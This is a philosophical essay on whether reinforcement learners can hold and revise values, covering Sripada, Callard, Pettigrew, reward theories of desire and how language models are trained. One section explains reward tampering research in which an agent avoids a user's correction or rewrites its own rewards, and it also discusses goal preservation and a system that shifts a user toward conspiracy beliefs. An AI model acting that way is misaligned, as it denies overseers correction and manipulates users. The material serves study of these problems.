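On Sripada's account, biology fixes only the basis on which people form attachments, so step 1 does not mean that people are born with a list of everything they will ever love. Sripada gives the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A boy who watches the games with his father and friends innately finds company and athletic skill rewarding. Through a process Sripada calls reward attachment, the team itself becomes rewarding to him.

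### Sripada's replies

The argument still applies to an agent in a richer world. Sripada accepts that a complex reinforcement learner can deliberate, plan and control its impulses, but a better planner with the same reward function would only be better at getting cheese. Making the agent's choices partly random doesn't avoid the argument either. If the agent follows its estimates nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite, it will sometimes get grapes, but this only makes it less predictable.

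A higher-order reward function looks more promising. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward function that favours cheese and one that favours grapes, and a higher-order function rewards it for picking the healthier diet. It might then give up cheese. Sripada replies that somebody has to specify the higher-order function too, and the agent cannot revise that one. This is true, but the agent has still found fault with its preference for cheese, and its highest standard is the only one it cannot criticise.

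The designers could also reward the agent for doing "whatever morality requires" and leave it to work out what that is. Suppose the agent starts with the principle of deceiving people whenever this benefits it. It asks, as Kant recommended, whether it could rationally will everyone to follow this principle, finds that it could not, and stops deceiving people. Sripada responds by imagining an agent rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require. This agent could follow the same reasoning, but the conclusion would have no "motivational grip" on it.

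The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly held that a person's reasons depend on her existing motivations. If so, the selfish agent has no reason to be honest when lying benefits it. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, examines some recent arguments for this view and finds none of them sufficient. Sripada's argument doesn't depend on the view, since it requires only that a reason to be honest would not move the agent. But the selfish agent's case doesn't reveal a flaw in the agent that aims at morality, which can criticise and discard every specific principle it holds. The difficulty with that agent is more practical. Knoks and Slavkovik call turning moral good into something an agent can pursue a hard engineering question, and an agent rewarded by an imperfect detector of moral behaviour would learn to satisfy the detector.

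The last reply compares reward with the starting beliefs of a Bayesian. Suppose one person thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a coin is biased, and another thinks it is 0.9. Evidence that is 99 times as likely if the coin is biased raises their probabilities to about 0.92 and 0.999. With enough evidence the starting point hardly matters, unless someone begins at exactly 0 or 1. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would also converge on the right aims, given enough experience.

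Sripada thinks this matches up the wrong parts. Beliefs change with evidence, so they correspond to value estimates and policies. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard for judging beliefs. Accuracy is often measured as the squared difference between a probability and the truth. If the coin is biased, believing so with probability 0.9 gives an error of 0.01, and believing so with probability 0.1 gives an error of 0.81. More tosses change the beliefs but not the rule that a smaller error is better.

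### Can the agent revise what reward learning cannot?

Sripada is right that reward learning cannot show that a reward function is mistaken. De Font-Reaulx proposes treating reward as evidence, which would let an agent distrust some of its rewards, but Sripada could make the same argument about whatever hidden quantity the agent is trying to estimate. However, an agent may be more than a reward learner, so it may have other ways to revise its aims. For example, the agent that learned its moral rules from a judge changed its priorities in response to the judge's correction, not to its reward function.

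The football fan also shows that what people find rewarding can change after birth. If a boy can become attached to the Lions, the cheese agent might become attached to grapes and then choose them knowingly. Even if the basis of attachment stays the same, as Sripada can say, a basis as broad as enjoying company allows attachment to a gang or a lifeboat crew, so someone with bad attachments may still be able to form better ones.

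Sripada could answer that every process of revision starts from something the agent did not choose. But that seems true of any mind, and it doesn't always excuse. In his own comparison, a believer cannot learn her way out of the aim of accuracy, yet we still criticise her for ignoring evidence. A more plausible excuse for the agent with the bad reward function is that it cannot respond to moral reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, holding someone responsible means, roughly, attributing certain powers and capacities to her and seeing her behaviour as arising from them in the right way. If the relevant capacity is responding to moral reasons, an agent that responds to them because of its reward function could be responsible.

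To exclude that agent too, Sripada would have to claim that any unchosen starting point removes responsibility. That claim is close to the philosopher Galen Strawson's older argument that you are responsible for acting on a preference only if you are responsible for having it. Sripada says his argument does not depend on Strawson's. That seems right for agents with bad reward functions but not for reinforcement learners in general.

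Step 2 also assumes that the agent ranks its options by expected reward. If reward only shapes an agent, as Turner argues, a robot trained to fetch cheese may come to care about something else, such as pleasing whoever is in the kitchen. It could then know where the cheese is and still bring grapes to a guest who prefers them. Sripada's definition of knowing requires accurate estimates of reward, so it implies that the robot does not act knowingly, even though the robot isn't ignorant of anything that matters to it.

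The man who stopped admiring toughness might have noticed how frightened his sons were of him. He would then have been finding fault with one thing he cared about by appealing to another. Sripada could say that the man's reward function had always favoured his sons' happiness, and that he had only learned what toughness does to them. One could redescribe almost any change of values this way, so examples of people changing their values can hardly count against step 3.

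### Working towards a value one does not yet have

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes changes of value that do not start from something a person already fully cares about. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains her view with two students in a music class, Brad and Jane. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane also wants to learn to love music for its own sake, and would refuse a trick that got her the grade without teaching her to love it. She does not love music yet and has to force herself through symphonies, sometimes by promising herself chocolate, and she cannot say what she hopes to find in them.

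Callard calls what Jane is doing aspiration. Jane's reason for listening can't just be that music is valuable, because she doesn't yet appreciate that value. It can't just be the grade or the chocolate either, because then she would be like Brad. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a special kind of reason, which Callard calls proleptic. It reflects both what appeals to Jane now and the person she is trying to become. The change is usually gradual. According to another review of the book, Thomason's *Aspiration*, Callard thinks that people who decide to have children have usually imagined parenthood and watched other people's children for some time beforehand.

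Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because it took him outdoors and cleared his mind. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed other things to like, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though they changed. Jane can't say what she sees in music, but people rarely understand their goals fully, and she can at least point to people she respects who love it.

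If Katsafanas is right, Sripada can accept aspiration too. Running brought Katsafanas rewards he had not foreseen, which raised his estimates. TD learning could also explain how chocolate makes both Jane and Brad look forward to symphonies. Unlike Brad, though, Jane rejects rewards that would not help her appreciate music. A reinforcement learner could do this if its reward function favoured becoming a music lover and it had a model of how training changes it. Callard's view would be a counterexample to Sripada's only if Jane were responding to the value of music itself before anything in her existing motivations favoured it. Her admiration for people who love music makes this hard to establish.

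### Choosing for a later self

Jane wants to change, but other people foresee a change in their values and don't know whether to welcome it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017) describes Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She currently values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and conservation would suit her values well. But police work would make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Should she choose by the values she has now or by those she would come to have?

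Following the later values can be impossible. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that meets her present literary standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, they will stay the same and she will wish she had. Following later values can also lead to a terrible choice. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits two weeks, there will be no such risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not want a different one, but this is not a good reason to conceive now.

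Pettigrew rejects the suggestions that people's deepest values never change, that higher-order preferences can settle which values to apply, and that there is one objectively correct set. He proposes that we treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and choose by a weighted average of their values. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he wrote his book on the subject after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

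Suppose Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. If he signs up, he can't withdraw later. He likes the idea now, but knows he will prefer to give the money to his children once retired. He now rates giving to charity at 10 and to his children at 4, while his retired self will rate them at 2 and 9. If his present self gets a weight of 0.6, charity scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and his children score 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, so he should sign up. With equal weights, charity scores 6 and his children 6.5, so he should not.

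The average also depends on the scale of each self's ratings. Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures, which we can measure equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we doubled the retired self's ratings, to 4 and 18, they would represent the same preferences, but with the original weights, charity would now score 7.6 and the children 9.6. The method therefore needs a way to compare how strongly two selves care.

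The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have never had a child may be unable to know how much they would value being a parent. They could assign probabilities, say 0.7 to valuing it at 10 and 0.3 to valuing it at −5, which gives 5.5 on average. Paul objects that choosing on the basis of such figures would not be authentic. Predicting that a later self will value something does not by itself give the present self a reason to value it.

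### Judging by the present or the future reward function

An engineer who can change a machine's reward function puts the machine in a position like Fernando's. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways for it to evaluate the future. If R₁ is its reward function now and R₂ and R₃ are the functions it will have at the next two steps, it can plan to maximise either of these totals:

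by the future functions: R₂(state 2) + R₃(state 3)

by the present function: R₁(state 2) + R₁(state 3)

In one example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there but mistakenly gave it a reward of +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes a certain square, the user corrects the rewards to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also change either reward itself by standing on another square.

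To simplify, suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and only the final contents of the goal area count. The agent knows it will later act on whichever reward function it has at the time.

| Plan | Final contents | Score by present function | Score by future function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Let the user correct it | 1 diamond | −1 | 1 |
| Make both rewards +1 | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 1 | 3 |

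An agent that judges by its future function will set both rewards to +1. It changes its standard only because the new one is easier to satisfy, which is hardly a criticism of the old one. An agent that judges by its present function has no reason to make this change, but it does have a reason to avoid the user. It predicts that after the correction it would bring in a diamond, which it now rates at −1. That prediction is enough to give it a reason, even if it doesn't fear correction or care about its reward function for its own sake.

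Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent could have to influence its future reward function is to preserve it. One assumption is that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

An agent that plans as though it will always act on its present reward function has no reason to resist correction. It expects two rocks whichever way it goes, so it doesn't avoid the user. It walks past, gets the correction and starts collecting diamonds, perhaps after removing the rocks it has already pushed in. This agent accepts correction because it ignores how correction will change its behaviour, not because it sees that its standard was wrong. The two versions of TD learning in the cliff example may differ in the same way. Everitt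 and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the version that accounts for the agent's own later behaviour may tend to protect its reward function from changes, while the version that assumes the best move from then on may tend to ignore them.

Alternatively, the agent can treat the user's correction as evidence about the reward function the designers intended. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it will go to that square as soon as possible. Like Kurt with holiness, it can discover that it was wrong about its target, but it doesn't question the target itself. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more, or dismiss a valid correction if its assumptions about the evidence are wrong.

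### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Many AI researchers expect an agent with almost any ultimate goal to protect that goal, because keeping it makes achieving it more likely. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a means that rationality requires. While the agent has the goal, it can do everything the goal requires at that time, and after it has given the goal up, it has no obligation to pursue it.

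An online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* includes an objection about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest after the first unless she presses a button. According to the objection, she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue when she makes the choice that will prevent it. Southan replies that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, but that instrumental rationality does not forbid giving it up.

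The answer seems to depend on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue whatever she later thinks of it, not pressing the button is a poor choice by her present standard. If she wants to paint it only for as long as painting appeals to her, she loses nothing by letting the desire go. Everitt and colleagues' agent is like Marian in the first case, because it applies its present reward function to later states. Rationality alone doesn't require an agent to have goals of this kind. But Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality biases even an agent with randomly chosen desires towards preserving them.

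None of this settles which changes an agent should accept. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this question for machines that serve people whose preferences change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He doesn't want that now, so he rates the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he will rate each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. If it always uses his initial preferences, it doesn't show him any. But if he had been a believer from the start, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever.

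Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should aim for and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. For example, if Bob is a boy who hates the idea of piano lessons but would come to love them, many parents would make him start.

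## Does training on reward give an artificial agent values of its own?

If a boy's parents make him take piano lessons and he comes to love playing, the love is his, even though the lessons were their idea. An engineer who trains a robot by reward also changes what it does, but perhaps she only gives it habits that suit her. To have values of its own, the robot would at least have to want something. On one theory of desire, wanting something is a matter of how it affects the agent's reward learning, which would make it fairly easy for a machine to want things.

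### Desire as what drives learning

Many philosophers hold that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, so he doesn't seem to want the radios on. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot move but hope for sunshine and dread storms. They seem to have desires without any disposition to act.

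In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that action and pleasure are only typical effects of desire, and that its essence lies in reward learning. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), make this idea the basis of a theory of good will and virtue. On their reward theory of desire, to desire something intrinsically, for its own sake, is to represent it in a way that contributes to the signal that drives reward learning. (They use "reward" for the thing desired, not for a number.)

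In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) retells the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a better partner. When he steps back in rhythm with her, she smiles, and his brain releases a learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. If the smile had this effect because it signified her approval, then he intrinsically desires her approval. He still desires it when he is asleep, because his brain remains organised so that signs of approval would produce the signal.

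Arpaly and Schroeder point out that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose their motivation to act. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that desires might need the dopamine system to lead to action even if not all of them are located there. Some might come from judgements about what would be best. The same journal's review of *Three Faces of Desire* objects that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person deserves or works for, while in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. We can learn what desire is by discovering how reinforcement works only if the two senses coincide.

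### Could a pole-balancing program want anything?

The reward theory does not require consciousness or a body. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies it to an actor-critic system that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Tan first uses Nicholas Shea's theory of mental content to argue that the system really represents things. Roughly, Shea's theory says that a system's internal states have content if the system uses their correlation with other things to bring about some outcome reliably, and does so because of a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback. The trained program can right the pole whichever way it tips, and it learned this from feedback. Tan then argues that the reward contributes to a positive learning signal, so the program treats something as a reward in the theory's sense and can plausibly have desires.

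Tan calculates the error as the reward minus the expected reward and leaves out the estimate for the next state, which makes it harder to see what the program could want. Suppose the program receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. It estimates the value of a tilting pole at −0.8, then pushes the cart and brings the pole nearly upright, a state whose value it estimates at −0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − (−0.8) = 0.62. The program's representation of the nearly upright pole helped produce a positive learning signal, even though the reward was 0.

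On Schroeder's theory, this apparent desire for an upright pole would not be intrinsic, because an intrinsic desire must be able to keep producing the signal without depending on an association with something else. If the engineers removed the penalty for falling and kept training the program, its estimates would drift towards zero and the upright pole would stop producing signals.

An intrinsic desire would have to involve whatever directly produces the reward. Juan's brain turns his representation of the smile into a learning signal, whereas in the usual set-up for a machine, separate software checks the pole's angle and sends the learner a number. We could count that software and the learner as one system, just as we count Juan's dopamine neurons as part of Juan. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference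 frame, and deciding where the agent ends seems to be a choice of frame. But if the machine has intrinsic desires only when we draw that line in a certain place, they are a poor basis for calling its values its own.

Engineers also often stop training a robot once it works well. After that, nothing contributes to a learning signal, so the reward theory implies that the robot loses its desires when training stops, even though it behaves exactly as before. Either the theory's requirement for desire is too strict, or the robot's behaviour was never good evidence of desire.

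On less demanding theories of desire, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters that use a language model to plan their days. One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. On such a theory, this character wanted a party, though it got the goal from a written description and not from reward.

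### Wanting before the reward arrives

Pober thinks the reward theory locates desire in the wrong half of the learning system. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs but tries them to please her host and loves them. In another, Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. The frog legs produced a positive learning signal in Marge and the Milky Way a negative one in Homer, so the original theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along and that he hadn't wanted the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge wanted a certain taste and didn't know frog legs had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that she formed a new desire at dinner.

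His stronger argument is about timing. A desire gets someone to pursue a thing, so it has to be active before she has it. Received reward comes too late to prompt the pursuit, but expected reward rises as soon as she sees a sign that the thing is coming. Pober therefore identifies desiring something with the reward system's expectation that it will be rewarding. This brings desire much closer to a value estimate. A robot that has stopped learning but still chooses by its value estimates would keep the expectation but lack the learning signals that Pober's account also includes.

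Arpaly and Schroeder reject this proposal because predictions can be true or false and desires cannot. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in how we should use them. If you believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and wake up to clouds, you should revise the belief. If you want it to be sunny and have a weather machine, you should switch it on. The light-seeking robot's estimates fit Pober's account, since the same numbers were only predictions until the robot began to steer by them.

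### Goals and the effects of actions

A trained machine may have goals even if it has no desires. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents with goals but that supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, cannot. His example is AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training procedure compares AlexNet's answer with the correct label and adjusts the program's connections. AlexNet learns to respond selectively to pandas, which is enough for agency on a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin considers this theory too lenient. He argues that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but no goals, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next and it learns only to get each one right.

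A reinforcement learner has to take account of what its actions lead to. A coffee-making agent, for example, learns to grind the beans because grinding them lets it make coffee. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and on his view an agent is a system whose outputs result from learning with this sensitivity.

His definition excludes some systems that engineers call agents. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A planner that receives a complete model of its environment and learns nothing is not an agent either. A robot whose training has stopped remains an agent, because past learning of the right kind still explains what it does.

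The most difficult case is a second network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's action in every state. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because it learned from the original's examples and not from the consequences of its own actions. He also denies that a molecule-for-molecule replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would be an agent. But the two networks could end up with identical connections. They would then do the same things as a result of the same immediate causes, so it is odd that only one should have a goal.

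Even if Butlin is right, such a goal falls short of a value. It lets us judge the agent's actions by whether they contribute to greater reward, but the agent need not recognise or care about that standard. The standard is still reward even if training has left a robot trying to please whoever is in the kitchen. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2024) goes further for systems that use a model to search ahead, which he thinks can act for reasons. But the coffee-making agent might use a model to work out that grinding leads to a reward without being able to ask whether that reward is worth having.

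### Wanting a drug and valuing it

People also want things that they don't value. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), described an addict who wants to take a drug, wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not endorse. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", an addict who has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), distinguished wanting from valuing more sharply. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. Watson thought that she does not value this at all, however strong the urge.

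Reward theorists disagree about how to describe the addict. According to Pober, research by Berridge and Robinson suggests that drugs make the brain consistently overestimate the reward they will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that the addict's motivation exceeds her desire for the drug, so she is less to blame. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is the desire. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* also thinks that a craving is what a strong, unsatisfied desire is like. In an example from the book, a parent leaves infants in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. We would think even worse of a parent who did so to watch a football match. The reviewer suggests that the addict's desire may have overwhelmed her self-control, whereas the football fan probably had little self-control in the first place. On any of these accounts, we can't tell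 from the strength of a desire whether the person endorses it.

Endorsement may also matter less than Frankfurt and Watson supposed. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim from slave-catchers although he thinks of Jim as somebody's property. Arpaly and Schroeder consider Huck praiseworthy because he acts on a desire that everybody be treated with respect. If they are right, the principles Huck would endorse are worse than the desire that moves him, and a machine's desires might likewise be good even if it doesn't endorse them. But their verdict depends on exactly what Huck wants. If he only wanted never to turn in a friend, he would deserve no praise, since that desire would also lead him to protect a friend who was planning a murder. It would be at least as hard to determine exactly what a robot wants.

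### A second layer of value estimates

An engineer might try to build endorsement into a learner by adding a second layer of value estimates, which rate the learner's motives as the first layer rates its actions. Suppose a robot can recharge at two docks, which bring rewards of 2 and 5 and have no later effects. A fault adds 4 to every TD error at the first dock, so the estimate for that dock settles at 6, where the error is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. The robot therefore prefers it to the better dock, which it estimates at 5. The second layer records the reward the robot actually receives when it acts on each estimate, which is 2 at the first dock and 5 at the other. If this layer can override the first, the robot goes to the better dock.

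The robot has now resisted something like a craving, and there is a good reason to let the second layer override the first, because it estimates the same reward more accurately. An addict can discount her craving in the same way if she knows that the drug never feels as good as the craving leads her to expect. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict might reject the drug even if it felt as good as he expected, because of what it does to his family. A second layer that only corrects forecasts of reward cannot reproduce that objection.

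The engineer could train the second layer on a different reward function, so that it gives a low rating to motives that harm others. The two layers would then conflict about what to pursue, and something would have to decide between them. Watson raised this problem against Frankfurt, arguing that a desire about other desires is still a desire and has no authority over them just because it is about them. The engineer could just as easily let the robot's cravings override its ratings of them. Frankfurt thought that a person can end the regress of desires about desires by committing herself decisively to one of them. A machine could end it by having only two layers, but that would be a fact about how it was built and not a commitment.

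Watson held that values get their authority from their content, because they are judgements about what is worth doing. If he is right, a second layer's outputs count as endorsement only if they are already judgements of this kind. Rating one set of value estimates with another doesn't show whether value estimates can be such judgements, which was the original question.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Chris Heathwood's related distinction between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons from its basic goals to that action, but not when it acts from rote habit or because a drug has hijacked its desires. A planning robot could easily meet this condition. But an addict can also reason carefully about how to reach her dealer, so the suggestion depends on knowing what counts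 as a system of desires working normally. For a robot, the obvious standard is what its designers intended.

### Whose reward function is it?

One objection is that the values belong to the agent's designers, because they chose the reward function to get something they wanted and the agent is only a means to it. The usual reply is that evolution set the reward function for humans, yet we still regard a person's love of sweet things or of her children as her own.

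In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguish an agent's fitness, which measures how well it does from the standpoint of evolution or a designer, from the reward it learns by. They define the best reward function as the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness across the environments they might face. In one of their simulations, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness depended only on how much it ate. The boxes held no food for the first half of its life, but the best reward functions still rewarded it for opening them, so it had already learned how when food appeared.

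An agent of this kind has a taste for opening boxes, which its designers never cared about for its own sake. So even if they chose every number in its reward function, its rewards need not match their aims. Similarly, people's taste for sugar now often works against their health. However, this shows only that the agent's rewards can differ from its designers' purposes, and a tool can also have features its maker doesn't care about.

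Unlike evolution, designers have purposes. Suppose neuroscientists secretly rewire a woman's brain so that she will love gardening and look after their garden. Most people would hesitate to call this love fully hers. But they would probably also hesitate if a blow to the head, which has no purpose, had the same effect. In both cases, she acquired the love in a way that bypassed everything she already cared about. A newborn baby or an untrained network has no earlier values to bypass, so this can't be an objection to the first values either of them acquires. It is a stronger objection to retraining a robot that already has values, which designers can do whenever they like, whereas a boy learning the piano will eventually be able to tell his parents that he prefers the drums. Even if a reinforcement learner had values of its own, Sripada's question of whether it can be morally responsible for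 what it does would remain open.

### Why follow the values one has?

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot does have values of its own, and the highest is punctuality. A patient on crutches is blocking the corridor, and the robot will be late unless it pushes past him. The fact that the robot values punctuality does not by itself settle what it ought to do.

The philosopher Sharon Street defends constructivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's values and the facts. If the robot also values patients' safety, and pushing past would endanger this one, it may have most reason to wait even though its strongest impulse is to push. It can therefore be wrong by the standard of its own values. But if nothing it values counts against pushing, it has no reason to wait. Street accepts this kind of consequence, holding that a perfectly consistent Caligula who cared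 above all about making others suffer would have most reason to torture people.

Street also holds that valuing takes more than being moved to act. Someone who claims to have decisive reason to be in Rome today, knows that she must fly to get there, and sees no reason to fly is not really making a judgement about her reasons. A robot that plans can derive its means from its ends, and so meets part of this requirement. A model-free robot that just takes the action with the highest estimated value does not, and constructivism may give it no reasons at all.

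Constitutivists try to derive normative authority from what it is to be an agent. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a reason, and she argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity and, to be consistent, everyone else's. A robot that cannot step back from its highest value estimate never faces this question. If it could, and if "humanity" covers any being that can reflect in this way, her argument would apply to it whatever its reward function favoured, and it would have to count the patient's safety as a reason to wait.

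David Enoch objects that the robot could dismiss this argument by conceding that it is not an agent in Korsgaard's sense. It could call itself a "shmagent", which is like an agent but without the commitments she describes, and ask why it should be an agent instead. Defenders of constitutivism reply that asking for a reason already means taking part in the activity whose rules are in dispute. That is a good reply to a robot that asks, but it gives no reason to one that pushes past the patient without asking.

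For a normative realist such as Enoch, the patient's safety matters whether or not the robot, its designers or anyone else values it. The robot ought to wait, and training it to value punctuality more would not change this. Its values have authority only when they match what really matters, or when it matters that the robot gets what it values. The realist can also accept that the robot might know all this and still not be moved to wait, since on this view an agent can have a reason that does not motivate it.

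Realists have more trouble explaining how the robot could find out what matters. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argued that evolution shaped people's values to help them reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched a moral truth that is independent of them. A realist can reply that the robot's designers, unlike evolution, could choose a reward function that matches the moral truth as they understand it. The match would then be no coincidence if the designers' moral beliefs were reliable, but Street's argument calls those beliefs into question.

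## Do today's AI systems judge by learned value estimates?

Designers would need to know how a hospital robot makes choices before they could check its values. Some AI systems use learned value estimates to choose. AlphaGo, for example, uses a value network when it searches for a move. The language models behind chatbots and coding agents also learn from reward, but they normally answer people without using a value network.

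### Critics and group averages

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human writing. They then train it to act as an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy and each token is an action. An answer often receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

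One common method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a critic alongside the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the critic starts as another copy of the language model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that it is typically as large as the policy. While the model is partway through an answer, the critic estimates how much reward the answer will receive. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a certain step, training makes that step more likely. Developers normally drop the critic before release because the policy can write answers without it. The resulting chatbot has been shaped by value estimates but doesn't use them when it answers.

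Other methods never train a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the training software compares their rewards. *DeepDiver* (2025) gives the formula:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would still have had a reward of 1, but its advantage would have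 been only about 0.6. An expected reward therefore has less effect on training, much as it produces a smaller response in a dopamine neuron.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer contains a good idea but has a mistake in the last line, training discourages the idea along with the mistake. An accurate critic could have separated the two, because its estimate would have risen after the idea and fallen after the mistake.

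### Learning without stored estimates

PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as Hayden and Niv think brains may do. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these methods don't need value estimates to act but still need them to learn. The methods make successful actions more likely, and they have to measure success by the total reward that follows an action. In the simplest version, the learner adds up the rewards that follow an action and strengthens the action in proportion to the total. The total from one attempt is a rough estimate of the total to expect.

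Fox and Loewenstein call such estimates "volatile" because the learner doesn't keep them from one episode to the next and can't consult them when it acts. But the learner still needs them, because the immediate reward alone would never teach the coffee-making agent to grind the beans. The immediate reward is enough only in problems like choosing between slot machines, where a choice has no later effects and the expected reward is also the expected total. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that experimenters' preference for such problems has made policy-gradient methods look more independent of value estimates than they are.

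GRPO's group average fits their description. In the example, 0.25 is an estimate of how much reward the model can expect from that question, and the software discards it after the update. But if we treat a whole answer as one action, a question with a single reward is like a slot machine, and calling 0.25 a value estimate adds little to calling it the average reward.

Fox and Loewenstein also argue that a policy-gradient agent is the entire algorithm, including the part that updates the policy. On this view, an agent that learns by GRPO does compare its answers with what it could expect. The released chatbot is only that agent's policy, without the part that made the comparisons.

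### Does a reward model judge answers?

Whether an essay is helpful or a joke is tactless is harder to check than a maths answer, so developers often use a reward model, a network that scores answers. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the network to predict the choices. A standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

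If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, so these scores, like many value estimates, have no fixed neutral point. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a critic estimates that score before the answer is finished.

A reward model ranks answers much as a judge would, but it learns to predict which answer people will pick. A bookmaker can likewise offer accurate odds on a literary prize without having an opinion about any of the novels. Predicting people's choices across thousands of topics does seem to require picking up on what makes answers good, such as accuracy and tact, but the reward model learns the raters' mistakes too. If they tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, scoring the correct answer higher counts as an error in training. The reward model also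 can't give a reason for a score or decide that a question is too unclear to score.

Developers sometimes ask a language model to grade answers against written principles and explain its grades. This looks more like judging, because the grader can cite the principle an answer violates. But any judgement here comes from how the language model applies the principles, and whether that involves value estimates depends on what happens inside the model.

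### Forecasts inside language models

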